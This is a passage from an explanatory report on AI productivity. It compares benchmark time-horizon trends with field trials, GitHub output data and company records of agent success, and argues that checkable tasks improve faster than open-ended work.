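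This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. If AI cuts the time needed by 5 percent on 70 tasks and by 50 percent on another 30 of the same length, it cuts the total time by 18.5 percent. A trial in which programmers hold back those 30 tasks will measure a saving of 5 percent.

Timing was also unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR thinks the second trial's estimates are probably too low and are only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed programmers up.

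### From code written to software released

Faster coding may not lead to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because programmers in the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The figures below cover programmers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

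| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630 percent |
| Files changed | 290 percent |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180 percent |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Releases | 30 percent |

Growth rates for AI-assisted programming range from 30 to 1,630 percent, depending on what is measured. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from the higher figure to the lower one to weak links, which are steps that people still do and that have not sped up at the same rate. People still have to review code, decide what to release and prepare the release.

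Their estimate of how well AI output can replace human effort at each stage is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort matter equally, a single stage with this elasticity follows the formula:

output = ((code⁻³ + human effort⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

With both inputs starting at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code, or any larger amount, raises it by 26 percent. Further growth has to come from increasing the human input, or from AI taking over more of the reviewing and releasing.

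Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. The new applications may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

The GitHub study was not a randomised trial, so programmers may have adopted the tools just as they were becoming busier. To check for this, the study matched people on their earlier activity and repeated the analysis on coding tools without AI. It leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it cannot measure quality directly.

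### Naam's comparison with company records

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at their staff's own tasks. In November 2026, Naam used such records from OpenAI and Google in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends are far too optimistic. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times longer, and six hours for Google, or 41 times longer.

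OpenAI published the first of these records, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports success without help. The 16-minute figure is Naam's adjustment of OpenAI's data, raised to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

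The Google figure covers only one period and comes from a similar chart published with Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research and development as a whole.

OpenAI's figures can also be used to roughly check the growth rate. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's. The last two come from drawing an S-shaped curve like METR's through each month's two success rates, with task lengths set at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

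| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent | 100 percent |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent | 169 percent |
| Task length at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 160 percent |
| Task length at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 30 percent |

The task lengths at 80 percent success are far outside the range of the two groups of tasks, so they are only approximate. Still, they support Naam's claim that this length has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. By Naam's rule of thumb that five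 points double the task length, task length should have grown 3.8-fold in seven months. Task length at 50 percent success came much closer to that prediction.

The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are less certain. METR's task lengths are the times needed by people new to a project, who can be many times slower than its regular programmers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, and that person works ten times faster, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. Impossible tasks also make the 80 percent threshold harder to reach. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and Naam can only estimate how many requests were impossible.

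The records also don't follow a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 28 to 54 percent of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 40 to 54 percent. That is a relative gain of 35 percent with no improvement in the agents. If people instead began to delegate harder work, the success rate would understate the agents' progress.

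### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Monitoring a training run has a fairly clear right answer, and so do most benchmark items. When a program can score the answers, a benchmark maker can test many models repeatedly with little effort. Judging open-ended work takes far more effort. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that experts needed dozens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a research paper in OpenAI's PaperBench.

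Training a model by trial and error requires the same kind of automatic scoring that benchmarks use, because a program has to decide which attempts to reinforce. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, even if the developer never trains towards a particular test. As a result, progress on benchmarks will tend to be faster than progress on work as a whole.

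The size of the effect depends on how much of a job is checkable. In this example, success rises from 45 to 62 percent on checkable tasks and from 20 to 22 percent on other tasks:

| | Share of checkable tasks | Start | End | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80 percent | 40 | 54 | 35 percent |
| Job | 20 percent | 25 | 30 | 20 percent |

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes eight software projects in biology. Agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct, so much of the human work shifted to checking. In one project, agents helped to rewrite STAR, a program that locates fragments of genetic material in a genome. The new version gave the same result as the original for more than 99.8 percent of the fragments in a test. The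 researchers could check this because they had the original program for comparison.

Agents did worse when the whole task was open-ended. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

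Witkin points out that in METR's original time horizon study, no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. METR found similar growth on messy and clean tasks, but a program could score even the messy ones, so the result does not establish whether growth is similar on work that has no automatic check.

If people do the grading, benchmarks can include work that is harder to check, as in OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the win rate of OpenAI's models against human professionals rose from about 10 to 35 percent in a year, a relative gain of 250 percent. Progress can therefore be fast on work that needs human judgement to grade. However, each GDPval task came with all the necessary information, which people in most jobs have to gather themselves.

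### How scores can understate usefulness

Benchmark scores sometimes understate what a model can already do. On PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent with the standard agent software and 24.4 percent with a version that made it work in small steps and use all the time allowed, a relative gain of 85 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 21 to 16.1 percent with the same change, so better results may depend on finding the right software for each model. Companies that use a model every day have more reason to find it than someone running a benchmark once.

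Output statistics can also lag behind what models can do, because firms need time to reorganise their work and a shortage of reviewers limits releases however good the code is. Low growth in output is therefore weak evidence of low growth in capability. Bottlenecks may not be permanent. thezvi reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

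People who use the newest models value them highly. OpenAI's researchers were asked what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (Infobae, 2026) describes another internal survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. But the researchers' use of agents also suggests that they value them. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose 62 percent between September and October, to $2,400.

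A small rise in reliability can have a large effect on use if it makes a task worth delegating. For example, suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand, or 27 minutes to explain it to a model and check the result, and must still do it by hand if the model fails. Delegating saves time on average only if the model succeeds more than 45 percent of the time (27 ÷ 60). At a 40 percent success rate, delegating takes 63 minutes on average, so the programmer has no reason to do it. At 54 percent, it takes about 55 minutes, so the programmer can delegate every task of this kind, although this saves only 9 percent of the time.
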